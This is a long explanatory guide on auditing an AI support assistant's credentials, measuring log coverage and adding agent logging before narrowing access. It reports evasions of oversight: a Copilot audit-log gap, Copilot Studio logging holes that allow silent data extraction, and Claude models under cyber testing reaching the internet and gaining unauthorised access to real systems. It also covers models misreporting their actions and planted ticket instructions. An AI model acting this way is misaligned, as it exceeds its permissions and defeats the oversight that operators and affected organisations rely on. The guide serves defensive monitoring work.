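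The estimate can also be too high. A list of OAuth grants and a list of cloud roles would hardly overlap, because they cover different kinds of access, so the formula would give a huge total. Poor matching also raises the estimate. If the team failed to recognise four of the 24 shared connections, the overlap would fall to 20 and the estimate would rise to 60.

The company should therefore treat 50 as a rough check on its search, and probably as a minimum, since the two lists came from such similar knowledge. Comparing the lists with network traffic would help more than another round of interviews, because traffic can reveal connections that nobody remembers.

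### What to record about each connection

A useful record tells an engineer what the connection can do and what would happen if someone switched it off. The entry for the assistant's shared database login might look like this:

| Field | Entry for the shared database login |
|---|---|
| Identity | Service account "fin_batch" |
| Credential type and age | Password, unchanged since 2021 |
| Scopes | Permissions of the "finance jobs" group |
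| Data reached | Billing data, including every customer's invoices |
| Read or write | Both |
| Owner | Head of billing; nobody yet for the assistant's use |
| Other users of the credential | Nightly billing job |
| Last use | Last night, program unknown |
| Log status | On, but both programs appear under one name |
| How to revoke | Disable the login, which also stops the billing job |

A credential's age is worth recording because old credentials often still work. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* reports that more than 64% of the exposed credentials it confirmed as valid in 2022 were still valid in January 2026. GitGuardian sells software that finds such credentials, but this figure comes from retesting the same set, so it doesn't depend on opinion. A key from a 2024 trial should count as live until somebody checks it with the system that issued it.

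The last field needs more than the name of a button. In Entra, according to Microsoft, an administrator can revoke organisation-wide permissions from the web page but needs a script or a programming interface to revoke those that individual users approved. Revoking a permission also doesn't stop users from approving it again, so an engineer who knows this can change the consent settings at the same time.

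The finished inventory would be valuable to an attacker because it shows where the company's most powerful credentials are. The company should restrict who can read it, and the assistant itself does not need access to it.

### Following access through groups, users and other agents

The permissions written next to an account are often only part of what it can do. Its effective access is everything it can do once a reviewer has followed all the routes by which it gains permissions. A small graph of the support assistant makes those routes easier to see:

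```
Support assistant --- static API key -----> Ticketing: every ticket
Support assistant --- full-scope token ---> CRM: every customer record
Support assistant --- OAuth grant --------> Email: every mailbox

Support assistant ---+
                     +--- shared login ---> "Finance jobs" group
Nightly billing job -+                             |

v

"Billing writer" role

|

v
                                      Billing data: read and write
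```

The assistant gets write access it doesn't need through the shared login. The login belongs to the "finance jobs" group, the group has the "billing writer" role, and the role allows reading and changing billing data. A reviewer who looked only at the login would find no permissions attached to it.

Groups can contain other groups, and a role granted on a folder or a whole cloud account commonly applies to everything inside it. If an assistant has a role on the whole account, someone who adds a new database there may give the assistant access to it without changing the assistant's settings. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners list unintended role inheritance as one way agents end up with too much access.

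Access that depends on the user is harder to record because it varies. Under a delegated permission, an application acts for the signed-in user and can reach no more than that user can. The same permission to read files covers far more for a finance director than for a new support worker. Scott adds that one agent may work for several employees with different access. For such an agent, the inventory should list the groups of people who can use it and treat the most privileged group's access as the upper limit. An application permission works with no user signed in, as Microsoft explains, and only an administrator can approve one. Its reach stays the same even when a junior employee uses the assistant.

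Agents can also gain access through each other. Suppose the company later connects the support assistant to a refunds agent that has its own payment credential. The assistant could then cause a refund by asking for one, even though it holds no payment credential itself. The reviewer should draw an arrow from the assistant to the refunds agent, and on to whatever that agent can reach. The refunds agent could also influence the assistant. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that if one agent fully trusts another, an attacker who compromises the trusted agent can affect the one that relies on it.

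To work out effective access, the reviewer starts at the assistant and follows every arrow until no new account, group, role or agent appears. This access is all the permissions found along the way, minus any that an explicit rule forbids. For a chain of agents it is an upper limit, because the refunds agent, for example, may reject large refunds. It makes sense to lower that limit only for restrictions that ordinary software enforces, since an attacker might manipulate a language model into violating its instructions.

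Even this graph leaves out indirect access. An assistant that can read every mailbox can read password-reset emails, and some of those would let it into accounts on systems it isn't connected to. The ticketing key carries a similar risk if customers paste passwords into their tickets. Nobody can trace every indirect route, but the reviewer should note the obvious ones beside the connection that creates them.

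### Ranking the list by possible harm

A company with 46 known connections can't examine them all at once. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend classifying an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. Three groups (high, medium and low) are probably enough for a first pass, and numerical scores would suggest more precision than anyone has.

Some permissions belong near the top whatever the application does. Microsoft's *Manage consent to applications and evaluate consent requests* advises careful consideration before approving access to all mailboxes or the ability to impersonate any user. The assistant's email grant would qualify. The company could restore deleted messages from a backup, but it couldn't undo the disclosure if a thief read the finance director's mail.

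The CRM token comes next because it could expose or delete every customer record. The shared database login has a narrower reach, and the company could correct altered invoices from backups if it noticed the changes. The ticketing key has no audit log, so after a theft nobody could tell which tickets the thief had read. That is a reason to rank it higher than its data alone would suggest.

Permissions can also be more dangerous in combination. Okta gives the example of an application that can both read customer data and change security settings, which would let an intruder steal the data and then switch off the audit logs. In the support assistant, strangers supply text through tickets, the CRM holds private data, and the email connection can send that data out. Ranking connections one at a time would miss this combination. The reviewer should therefore rank each AI system as a whole, then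 decide which of its connections to narrow first.

The company should rank unmatched connections too. If nobody knows what a key can do, the company should assume that it can do everything the receiving system allows. A key shouldn't drop to the bottom of the list because an automatic test fails to confirm that it's valid. GitGuardian found that companies that rank secrets only by such tests overlook 46% of the critical ones, many of them because software can't check them automatically.

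An old or blank "last use" date often isn't enough evidence to treat a connection as harmless and remove it first. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, tracks when accounts last tried to use each service and keeps that information for at least 400 days, depending on when the service began tracking. Its records of individual actions start in 2020 for file storage, in 2021 for a few other services, and in May 2023 for the rest. A blank entry may therefore mean only that nothing happened after tracking began. The information also includes failed attempts, so a recent date doesn't prove that the access worked.

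Which logs someone searches can matter as much as the period they search. AWS separates management events, such as creating an account, from data events, such as reading a stored file. According to AWS's support pages, a key's last use may have been a data event in AWS's file storage service. Someone who searched only the management events would miss that use and might wrongly conclude that the key was dormant.

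The inventory should therefore replace "unused" with "last used on this date", "no use recorded since this date" or "use not recorded". Only "use not recorded" is accurate for the ticketing key, and that won't change until the company adds a log.

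## Why is it hard to narrow access when there are no audit logs?

Engineers usually narrow access by checking which permissions a program has used and removing the rest. If the CRM's log shows that the support assistant read 4,000 customer records last quarter and deleted none, they will probably remove the delete permission from its token. This works only if the CRM logs deletions. If it doesn't, the log will show no deletions even if the assistant deletes records every day.

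The ticketing system in the example keeps no log, so it has no record of the assistant closing tickets. An engineer who took this to mean that the assistant never closes tickets, and removed its right to do so, would learn of the mistake from customers.

Log coverage is the share of a permission's uses that the log records, and it determines how strong the evidence from a blank log is. Suppose the assistant used a permission five times last month. If each use had a 40% chance of being logged, the chance that all five went unrecorded is 0.6⁵, or about 8%, so a blank log would be fairly good evidence against five uses. That chance rises to 59% at 10% coverage and 100% at zero coverage, where a blank log provides no evidence.

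Without logs, it is also harder to fix the mistake of removing a permission that was needed. The network administrator in 1Password's survey whose systems failed when a credential expired said that finding the cause "took forever", Help Net Security reports. An engineer who removed too many permissions from the ticketing key would face the same search, because a system without logs doesn't record refused calls either.

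### Five faults that make a log misleading

The simplest problem is that the receiving system never records the event. The ticketing system is an extreme case. Many systems record sign-ins and changes to settings but not reads of individual records, because reads are far more numerous and cost more to store. An assistant mostly reads, so such a log can be very long and still miss most of what the assistant does.

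An event can also appear under a shared or wrong identity. The invoice database in the example logs every query, but the assistant and the nightly billing job both appear as "fin_batch". If fin_batch changes an invoice at two in the morning, the billing job probably did it, but nobody can be sure which one made a change at two in the afternoon. The engineers therefore can't conclude that the assistant never writes invoices, even though every write is in the log.

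A commentary in SC Media describes teams that give an agent an ordinary user account, which makes its sign-ins look like an employee's. When many people share one agent, their actions can instead look like the agent's. In an article that the vendor Wing Security contributed to The Hacker News, a new employee with limited permissions asks a marketing agent about lost customers and receives details he couldn't have opened himself, but the log records only the agent's identity. Likewise, if support staff can put questions to the invented assistant, the CRM's log will show that the assistant opened a customer's record, but not who asked it to.

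To narrow a token, engineers need to know which resources the assistant uses and what it does with them, but some log entries lack the resource or the action. Suppose the CRM's log shows that the assistant's token made a successful call at 10:42, but not which record the call concerned or whether it read, changed or deleted anything. Engineers can tell only that the assistant needs some access to the CRM. Similarly, an email log that shows "message read" but not the mailbox wouldn't help them decide which mailboxes the assistant needs.

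A system may record an event but delete the entry too soon. Suppose customers ask every January for a statement of the past year's payments, and the assistant uses the CRM's export function only to produce these statements. If the CRM keeps log entries for 90 days, an engineer who checks in October will find no entries from before July, and so no record of an export.

Finally, a log entry may be complete but impossible to match to the assistant's task. Suppose the email log shows that the assistant opened a message in the finance director's mailbox at 10:42. Without a ticket number or another shared identifier, nobody can tell why. The assistant may have been looking for a refund approval that a customer mentioned, or following instructions that a stranger had planted in a ticket.

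Engineers tend to remove access the assistant needs when log entries are absent or deleted, but they tend to keep access it doesn't need when they can't connect an entry to a task, because even a malicious request is counted as use of the permission. A shared identity can also lead them to keep unneeded access, since the billing job's nightly writes make the assistant's write permission look necessary.

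### What the large providers leave out by default

A company can have several of these faults without having made any mistake of its own, because cloud and software providers decide which records come with a product, which cost extra and how long they last. In 2025 the main limits were as follows:

| Service | Records off by default or sold separately | How long records last |
|---|---|---|
| AWS | Reads of stored files are off until the customer turns them on and pays for them | The free event history covers 90 days and leaves these reads out |
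| Google Cloud | Reads of stored data are off for most services; the data warehouse BigQuery is an exception | 30 days by default for these records |
| Microsoft 365, including Copilot | Standard auditing is on for most business customers; longer storage needs a more expensive licence | 180 days as standard, or a year for some records with that licence |
| Salesforce | Detailed records of activity need a paid add-on | One day for the few detailed records available without it |
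| GitHub | The organisation's audit log is on | 180 days for most events, but seven days for copying code out or sending changes in |

Providers change these terms, and they vary by plan, so an administrator should check the settings on the company's own account.

The gaps in the table are largely in the logging of reads, and reading is most of what an AI assistant does. If an agent copies a code repository once a month, the copy would appear in GitHub's log for only one week in four. Turning on a missing log also doesn't recover earlier events. If the company starts recording reads in October, it won't see the exports until January.

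### When the log is on and still misses events

On 4 July 2025, Zack Korman of the security training company Pistachio found a fault in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that works with a company's documents and email. When a user asked Copilot to summarise a file, the audit log normally showed that Copilot had opened the file on the user's behalf. In Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, Korman explains that no entry appeared if the user asked Copilot to leave the link to the file out of the summary. The entry was missing even for files the user had never opened through Copilot.

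Korman noticed the missing log entries by chance while trying to generate entries to test a product, so ordinary users had probably caused the same gaps by accident. Michael Bargury, the chief technology officer of the security company Zenity, had reported the problem to Microsoft a year earlier.

Petri's *Microsoft Fixes Critical Copilot Flaw Allowing Audit Log Evasion* reports that Microsoft rated the fault "important" and fixed it on 17 August. Microsoft told Korman that it had no plans to disclose the fault to customers. A company that used its summer 2025 logs to work out which files Copilot needed could therefore have relied on incomplete records without knowing it. The OECD's AI incident database entry, *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files* (2025), says that nobody had reported direct harm. The lack of reports is less reassuring than usual because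 the fault removed the evidence that would have revealed harm.

Even when Copilot's logging works, an engineer has to know what to search for. When Copilot opens a file, the log records a "CopilotInteraction" event, not the "FileAccessed" event it records when a person opens one. Korman thinks this is the right design, since the user didn't open the file directly. But an engineer who searched only for "FileAccessed" would conclude that nobody had used the file.

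Datadog, which sells monitoring software, found a related problem in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building agents. Its researchers changed a test agent's settings, waited 24 hours and compared the log with the events Microsoft lists as recorded. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) reports that four kinds of change on the list left no entry: changing how users sign in to an agent, sharing it, publishing a new version, and changing the settings of the agent's own activity log.

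Someone with permission to edit an agent could have removed its sign-in requirement, turned off its conversation logging, published the edited agent and then extracted data as an anonymous visitor. Together, the gaps would have left the company with no record of the changes or the conversation.

Microsoft fixed the logging by 5 October 2025, and Datadog's researchers confirmed that all four kinds of change appeared in the logs. When they repeated the test in November, two were missing again. Those two were still unreliable in March 2026, and Microsoft's engineers said they couldn't reproduce the problem. Log coverage can therefore change without warning, so earlier test results may no longer hold.

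### How many uses a blank log can hide

When the log shows no use of a permission, simple statistics can put an upper limit on how often the assistant might use it. A run is one ticket, from first message to final reply. If each run has a chance *p* of using the permission, independently of the others, the chance that none of *n* runs uses it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

To find the highest plausible value of *p*, set this chance to 5%:

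(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*. So *n* × *p* is about 3, and

*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It gives a 95% upper bound. If the real rate were higher, more than 95% of samples of *n* runs would contain at least one use.

Suppose the engineers examine 600 runs and find no use of the right to merge duplicate customer records. The upper bound on how often the assistant uses it is 3 ÷ 600, or 0.5%. The assistant handles 20,000 tickets a year, so removing the permission could cause up to 100 failures a year.

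This calculation assumes that the log records every use. If it records only a share *c* of them, a run leaves a record of use with probability *c* × *p*. The rule of three then limits *c* × *p* instead of *p*, so the bound becomes

*p* ≈ 3 ÷ (*c* × *n*)

| Log coverage | Upper bound after 600 runs with no recorded use | Runs a year that might still use the permission |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.5% | Up to 100 |
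| 40% | 1.25% | Up to 250 |
| 0% | None | Anywhere from 0 to 20,000 |

At 40% coverage, 600 runs provide as much evidence as 240 fully recorded ones. At zero coverage the formula divides by zero, and collecting more runs doesn't help. The ticketing key has zero coverage, so the company learns no more from two years without a recorded use than it would from one day.

Even complete logs can't easily rule out rare uses. If a permission goes unused in a full year of 20,000 recorded runs, the upper bound on its use is still 0.015%, or three runs a year. Lowering that bound to one run a year would take 60,000 runs, or three years of logs. The assistant launched only in 2024, and its tasks have probably changed since then. The engineers are more likely to learn about a permission that matters once a year from someone who knows the work than from a log.

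The assumption that runs are independent is also doubtful. At 20,000 runs a year, the assistant completes 600 in about 11 days, and tickets from the same period tend to be similar. A sample from early October would contain none of the January exports, even if the log were reliable. Sampling the 600 runs from across the year would give a much more trustworthy bound.

The coverage figure also has to apply to the permission in question, because a log that captures 40% of all the assistant's actions might capture every read and no exports. The correction assumes that the log misses uses at random. In the Copilot fault, a person who wanted to hide could leave out the link, so coverage of deliberate misuse could have been close to zero whatever the average was. The corrected bound is useful for estimating how much routine work might break if a permission is removed, but it isn't good evidence that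 nobody has abused the permission.

### Two cases from Anthropic

Anthropic has disclosed two failures that show why it matters which records survive and whether anyone reads them. It uses classifiers, programs that check exchanges with a model, to block help with building biological weapons. From May 2025 to April 2026, these classifiers didn't protect the platforms where outside contractors talk to its models and rate the answers.

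Anthropic disclosed this in August in its *Risk Report* (2026). According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a setting meant only for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the recording of flagged exchanges. About 50,000 people had access during those 11 months and produced around 133 million exchanges. Reviewers received no alerts from the platforms, but they would also have received none if the classifiers had been working and nobody had asked about weapons.

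Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* reports that the setting stopped the classifiers' alerts from being logged. The raw transcripts still existed, so Anthropic could have another model, Claude Sonnet 5, check everything the users had written. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and all but 62 of the rest came from exercises in which people tried to provoke harmful answers.

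Staff read those 62 transcripts and a random 30 from the exercises, and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is decent evidence that little harm was done, and much better evidence than the company would have had without the transcripts. But according to The Next Web, staff didn't read a sample of the conversations that Sonnet 5 had judged harmless, so the review can't show how many dangerous ones the model missed. Anthropic concluded that other, similar gaps were now more likely to exist.

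In the second case, Anthropic had the records but hadn't checked them for the problem. On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment, Anthropic began reviewing stored transcripts of its own cyber security tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 runs and reports three incidents in which a Claude model under test reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. The earliest happened in April, but Anthropic identified all three within a day of starting the review.

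The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached hadn't detected the activity themselves. In a letter to Anthropic's chief executive, the US congressman Greg Casar (2026) complained that the first incident had gone unnoticed for roughly three months. He also asked whether anyone had collected network logs from the test environments and who was responsible for reviewing them. Network logs would have given an independent record of what the models contacted. Anthropic accepts that watching the evaluation logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

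Anthropic used stored transcripts to answer questions months later that nobody had thought to ask at the time. If the invented company had kept its assistant's transcripts since 2024, including each tool call and its result, it could search them for every ticket the assistant had closed, even though the ticketing system has no log. The transcripts would be a good guide to the permissions the assistant needs, but they wouldn't include calls that a thief made directly with a copied key.

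### Can code and documentation take the place of logs?

An engineer might argue that the company doesn't need logs because it can read the assistant's code and the ticketing system's documentation. This is largely right for a program with fixed behaviour, such as the nightly billing job, although Yeboah-Duako and Datta's study of cloud programs suggests that some calls may be hard to find even then.

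An agent's code still sets a useful outer limit on what the agent can do. Suppose the assistant has only two ticketing tools, "read ticket" and "reply to ticket", and ordinary software restricts each one to that action. The assistant can't delete a ticket through them, whatever a stranger writes in a message. Even without logs, the company could remove the key's permission to delete tickets, as long as nothing else uses the key. But the company can't confirm that from the assistant's code, because someone may have copied the key into a monthly reporting script on another server.

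The code doesn't show which tools the assistant uses within that outer limit, how often, or on which records, because those depend on the model's choices and on what customers write. For example, the "read ticket" tool accepts any ticket number, so the code alone would justify access to every department's tickets, although the assistant may only ever have opened tickets about billing and deliveries.

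Documentation has a different weakness because it describes how a system should behave, which may not match what it does. Microsoft's list of recorded events was wrong about Copilot Studio for at least several weeks. In Anthropic's cyber security tests, the models' written instructions stated that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the partner that ran the test environments had left the connection open without either company knowing. Anyone who reviewed the instructions instead of the network traffic would have concluded that the models couldn't reach outside systems.

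Code and documentation can reveal rare uses that logs may miss. An engineer who finds a function called "annual statement" in the code will know to ask about January, even if every log entry comes from October. But code and documentation show only what the assistant could do, so the company also needs a record of its activity to find out what it has done.

The company also shouldn't leave its most dangerous access in place just because logs are missing. If the email tool's code reads and sends only from the support mailbox, and the owners know of no other use, the company can reasonably narrow the grant from all mailboxes to that one immediately. This might break a forgotten use, but leaving the finance director's mail exposed for months is probably worse. The ticketing key is less urgent, and a wrong guess could leave customers without replies, so the company can record how the assistant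 uses the key before narrowing it.

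## How do you add logging before you narrow access?

The ticketing system keeps no log, so the company has to record the assistant's use of it somewhere else. Each call begins in the assistant's own software, which runs on one of the company's servers. It may pass through a gateway, a service between the assistant and its tools. It then leaves the company's network and reaches the ticketing system, which looks up the ticket in a database. Engineers can record something at each of these points, but none of them gives a complete record.

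### Where to record the assistant's calls

| Recording point | What it shows | What escapes it | Work required | Effect on a live service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receiving system's own log | Use of the credential by any program, often with the action and record | Event types the provider leaves out, and the person behind the request | A setting or a more expensive licence, if a log exists | Usually none |
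| Database | Queries and changes under each login | The ticket behind a query, and individual users when an application has one login | Turning on auditing and choosing tables | Can slow a busy database or fill its disk |
| Gateway | Tool, arguments and result of each call sent through it | Calls that go straight to the receiving system, and tools on the agent's own machine | Installing it and redirecting each tool | A short delay, and its failure stops every tool |
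| Agent's own software | Ticket, tool, arguments and result together | Other programs with the same credential, and scripts the agent runs | Changing and releasing code | Small, unless the new code has a fault |
| Network boundary | Destination, time and amount of data | The action and the record, because encryption hides them | Turning on connection records | Very little |
| Host (the server itself) | Which program started, opened a file or made a connection | The content of encrypted requests, and agents that run at a vendor | Installing monitoring software | Some processor time |

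The receiving system's log is usually the best place to start because it records every use of the credential. If a thief copies the CRM token and uses it from another country, only the CRM can record the calls.

A database log helps most when the company runs the database itself, as it does with its invoices. Auditing adds work to each query, so engineers should begin with the invoice tables and watch response times. They should also check what happens when the audit file fills up, because some databases can stop accepting queries until someone frees space.

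Only the assistant's own software has the ticket number, tool and arguments together. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, call this software the harness, meaning all the code that runs between one model call and the next. They have the harness write the records because a model may misreport what it read or why it acted. Asking the assistant to list its actions at the end of each ticket would therefore not produce a reliable log.

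Shah and Kathrotia tested their design on 240 multi-step runs with planted faults and report that checks needing no model added only microseconds of delay. An attacker could still steer an agent towards a route the harness doesn't record, which they list as an unsolved problem. For example, if the support assistant could write and run scripts, a script might contact the ticketing system without using either of the recorded tools.

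A gateway requires no change to the receiving system, and at first it should only record calls and pass them on. The July 2026 revision of MCP makes logging easier for tools that an agent reaches over the web. Each request must now include its method and tool name in headers, which are short labels outside the main message, so a gateway can log the tool's name without opening the message. Servers reject requests whose headers and contents don't match, according to the Model Context Protocol (2026) release candidate announcement.

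The header shows that the assistant called "read ticket", but not which ticket. The gateway has to read the message to record the ticket number, unless the tool's developer has copied that number into a separate header. Tools that run on the same machine as the agent often exchange messages with it directly, so a gateway never receives them.

Network and host records contain less detail, but the assistant can't easily avoid them. A network record might show that the company's server contacted the ticketing system at 14:06. A host record would also show which program opened the connection. If that program isn't the assistant, the engineers have found another user of the ticketing key.

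The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend several independent monitoring systems, so that operators can check an agent's reports against system logs. For the CRM, invoice database and email, the company can compare the receiving system's log with the assistant software's records. For ticketing, it can compare the software's records with the host's, but neither set would show a thief using the ticketing key from outside the company. Only the ticketing vendor could record that, so the company should ask whether the vendor keeps internal logs or plans to offer them.

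### Giving the assistant its own identity

On the invoice database, the assistant shares the login "fin_batch" with the nightly billing job, and better logs won't help until that stops. The first change should be to give the assistant its own login, "support_assistant", with the same permissions.

Keeping the permissions the same leaves the assistant able to change invoices, but it makes failures easier to diagnose. If engineers changed the login and the permissions together and the assistant then failed, they wouldn't know which change had caused the failure. With the permissions unchanged, any failure comes from the move to the new login, and the engineers can reverse the move by putting the old login back in the assistant's configuration.

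Adding the new login to the "finance jobs" group gives it the group's permissions, but engineers should also look for rules attached to "fin_batch" by name. For example, the database may accept "fin_batch" only from certain servers, or may have given it direct access to one table. They should test the new login on a copy of the database, then switch the assistant over on a quiet morning. The billing job keeps its old login.

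Here are some entries from the database log before and after the switch. SELECT means reading and UPDATE means changing.

```
BEFORE
02:00:04   fin_batch           UPDATE   invoices
14:06:31   fin_batch           SELECT   invoices
15:20:10   fin_batch           UPDATE   invoices

AFTER
02:00:05   fin_batch           UPDATE   invoices
14:11:47   support_assistant   SELECT   invoices
15:20:09   fin_batch           UPDATE   invoices
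```

Before the switch, the assistant might have made the 15:20 change. Afterwards, a similar change still appears under "fin_batch", so the engineers ask the head of billing, who explains that staff rerun failed invoices every afternoon. The inventory had missed this third use of the login.

Log entries from before the switch remain ambiguous, so the useful record of the assistant's invoice use begins on the day of the switch. The company should therefore separate the identities early, even if it doesn't plan to narrow the invoice permissions for months. It should also remove the old password from the assistant's configuration. Until someone changes that password, an attacker who copied it earlier could still use it to log in and would appear in the log as "fin_batch".

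The new login adds some risk because two credentials can now change invoices. But the assistant could already change them, and the company can now disable the assistant's access without stopping the billing job.

The same approach works for agents that run under an employee's account. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) describes a project planned at NIST, the American standards agency. Its aims include helping access systems distinguish agents from people and linking each action to the agent's own identity.

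### What to put in each record

A separate identity shows that the assistant read an invoice, but not which ticket led it to do so or who had written in. The record needs more fields. This one comes from the complaint about the double charge:

| Field | Example | What it helps engineers find out |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 14:06:31.482, universal time | The order of events across systems |
| Agent and version | support-assistant, 3.2 | Whether a use belongs to the current version |
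| User on whose behalf | Customer 88213, email address not verified | Whose request led to the action |
| Task identifier | 0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c | Which other records belong to this ticket |
| Tool | get_invoices | Which function the agent called |
| Arguments, or a digest | Customer 88213, March | What the agent asked for |
| Resource | Two invoices of customer 88213 | How much data the work needs |
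| Permission exercised | Read invoices | Which right to keep |
| Result | Allowed, two rows returned | Whether the call worked, failed or met a refusal |
| Credential identifier | support_assistant, password 1 | Which credential to narrow, and who else has it |

The log needs separate fields for the tool and the permission because one tool, such as "run query", can use several permissions. If the receiving system doesn't report the permission, engineers can work it out from the operation, much as PrivLess does for calls to Amazon's services.

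Many existing agent logs lack basic fields. Shah and Kathrotia describe a study in which researchers replayed agents' logs through a program that checked them against security rules. The logs never included times and rarely included approvals, so the program couldn't check a rule such as "no refund without an earlier approval" and could only flag risky types of action. Shah and Kathrotia also record how many times an agent has used each approval, which would reveal an agent using one approval for several refunds.

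The result field should distinguish completed actions from unfinished ones. Under the new MCP revision, a tool can return a request for more information, and the agent's software then resends the original call with the answer. If the call issues a refund, a log that counted both requests as completed would show two refunds when the customer received one. A dropped connection can also cause double entries, because the software has to repeat the request under a new request number.

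The credential identifier should be a name or a keyed fingerprint, never the password or token itself. If the CRM's log shows a use of the token with no matching record from the assistant, the mismatch is worth investigating, because another program may be using the token, someone may have stolen it, or a call may be missing from the assistant's log.

### Joining records with a task identifier

The assistant's software should create a random identifier when it opens a ticket and include it in every call. If each receiving system writes that identifier into its log, one search will find everything the assistant did for that ticket:

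| Time | Where recorded | Action | How it joins the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:06:29 | Assistant's software | Read ticket 51877 | Task identifier |
| 14:06:30 | CRM | Read customer 88213 | Task identifier |
| 14:06:31 | Invoice database | Read two invoices | Task identifier in a comment on the query |
| 14:06:40 | Email provider | Sent one message from the support mailbox | Message number |

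The email provider in this example has no field for the company's identifier. But it returns a number for each message it sends, and the assistant's software can save that number next to the identifier. If a system offers neither, engineers have to match entries by time and credential, which becomes unreliable when the assistant handles several tickets at once.

OpenTelemetry, a widely used open standard for collecting records from software, already has a way to carry such an identifier. It calls the steps of one task a trace and each step a span. A documentation example from the Model Context Protocol shows a tool call with this trace information:

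```
traceparent: 00-0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c-00f067aa0ba902b7-01
```

The first two digits give the format's version. The long string after them identifies the whole task, the shorter string identifies the step that made the call, and the final digits show whether the caller kept a record. Some software already sent this information with MCP calls, and the July revision standardized the field names. If every program along the way passes the value on, you can trace a call from the assistant through an MCP server to the database behind it.

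The identifier alone proves nothing, because any caller can attach any value. Shah and Kathrotia cite a test of a simple check on where data had come from. One planted line of text defeated the check in most of the runs it should have flagged. Matching each tool's reply to a real call by the software fixed the problem. The company should likewise trust an entry in the CRM's log only if the assistant's software recorded the same call.

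OpenTelemetry also has field names for AI agents, including the agent's identifier, its version and the conversation it belongs to. *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* lists these names as "Development", so they may still change. The project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026, and that repository had no official release by 21 August, according to Wang (2026) in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*. The company can use the names now, but should save the version of the conventions it followed with each record.

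The AI company TinyFish points out that the names identify the software that ran but not who authorised it to act, or within what limits. A company doing a retrofit would have to add its own fields for the user, the permission and the credential.

Many tracing systems also keep only a sample of traces, since engineers mainly use them to find slow or broken code. A system that kept one trace in ten would limit log coverage to 10%. The company should turn off sampling for tool calls or send those records to a separate audit log.

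### What the July 2026 revision did to MCP's logging feature

The July revision of MCP deprecated the protocol's Logging feature, which means developers shouldn't use it in new software. The Model Context Protocol's *Deprecated Features* (2026) gives its earliest removal as the first revision released on or after 28 July 2027, so it will keep working until at least then. Programs that run on the agent's own machine should instead write messages to the standard error stream, a basic output channel, and developers who want structured records should use OpenTelemetry.

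The Model Context Protocol's logging feature lets an MCP server send messages about its work to the agent's side, such as a warning that a database connection failed. A company that relies on these messages as its audit log is missing most of what it needs. The protocol's *Logging* (2026) allows a server to send messages about a request only if that request asks for them. It doesn't require the agent's software to save the messages, and it prohibits including personal identifying information in them.

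The removal of session identifiers may cause more trouble. Servers could previously give each connection an identifier, which a gateway could use to group the calls from one conversation. The Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists this removal among the major changes. A company whose logs group calls this way should add its own task identifier before it upgrades, or the log entries from each conversation will no longer be linked.

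The revision also calls for agents' software to send its name and version with every request instead of once per connection. That makes each record easier to read on its own, but the software supplies its own name, so the credential is much better evidence of which program made the call.

### How to measure log coverage

Once the new logging is on, engineers can measure its coverage by making test calls and counting how many appear in the logs. They should create a test customer, ticket and mailbox so that they can try changes and deletions safely. Each call needs its own marker, such as a made-up order number, because if they only compared totals, a duplicate record could hide a missing one.

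The test calls should cover every connection and every kind of action, including some that the receiving system should refuse. Engineers should make most of them through the assistant's tools and a few directly with the credential, as a thief would. They should then wait for delayed log entries to arrive before counting them.

Suppose the company makes 50 test calls and finds 46 records the next morning:

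| Connection | Test calls | Records found |
|---|---|---|
| Ticketing, recorded by the assistant's software | 10 | 9 |
| CRM | 15 | 14 |
| Invoice database | 10 | 10 |
| Email | 15 | 13 |
| **Total** | **50** | **46** |

Overall coverage appears to be 46 of 50 records, or 92%. But the four missing ones have different causes, so the engineers look into each one.

An engineer made the missing ticketing call from a laptop with a copy of the key. The call didn't go through the assistant, so the assistant's software didn't record it. Its logs will miss every call that anyone makes with the key outside the assistant.

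The missing CRM call was an export. The CRM's standard log leaves exports out, and the company has to buy an add-on to record them.

One of the email records, delayed by the provider, arrives that afternoon and brings the count to 47. The engineers decide to wait two days for records after future tests. The other email call had timed out. The test mailbox shows that the message was sent, but the assistant's software wrote a record only after receiving a reply, and none came. The engineers change the software to write one record before each call and another when the result arrives. If the second is missing, they know the outcome is uncertain.

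Coverage was complete for reading invoices and zero for CRM exports. The 92% figure doesn't show this difference, so the engineers should calculate coverage separately for each permission they might remove.

The number of test calls needed depends on how the log fails. If a setting turns the logging of exports on or off, two or three test exports will probably show whether it is on. If the log loses entries at random, small tests are weak evidence. A log that records only 55% of calls would still record all five calls in a five-call test about one time in twenty. By the rule of three, showing that coverage is above 95% takes about 60 test calls with no misses.

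Test calls also find only the faults that testers think to test for. Microsoft's log missed file access when Copilot was asked to leave out a link, and few people would have thought to try that request. The company should therefore also compare its logs of real work. It can look in the CRM's log for every CRM call that the assistant's software recorded last week, then look in the software's log for every call from the assistant that the CRM recorded. It should repeat the test calls every week or so, because Datadog found that events Microsoft had started recording could disappear from the log again.

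Engineers should label every test call and exclude them when working out what access the assistant needs. Otherwise the weekly test deletion will make it look as though the assistant needs permission to delete customers.

### Protecting the log from the assistant

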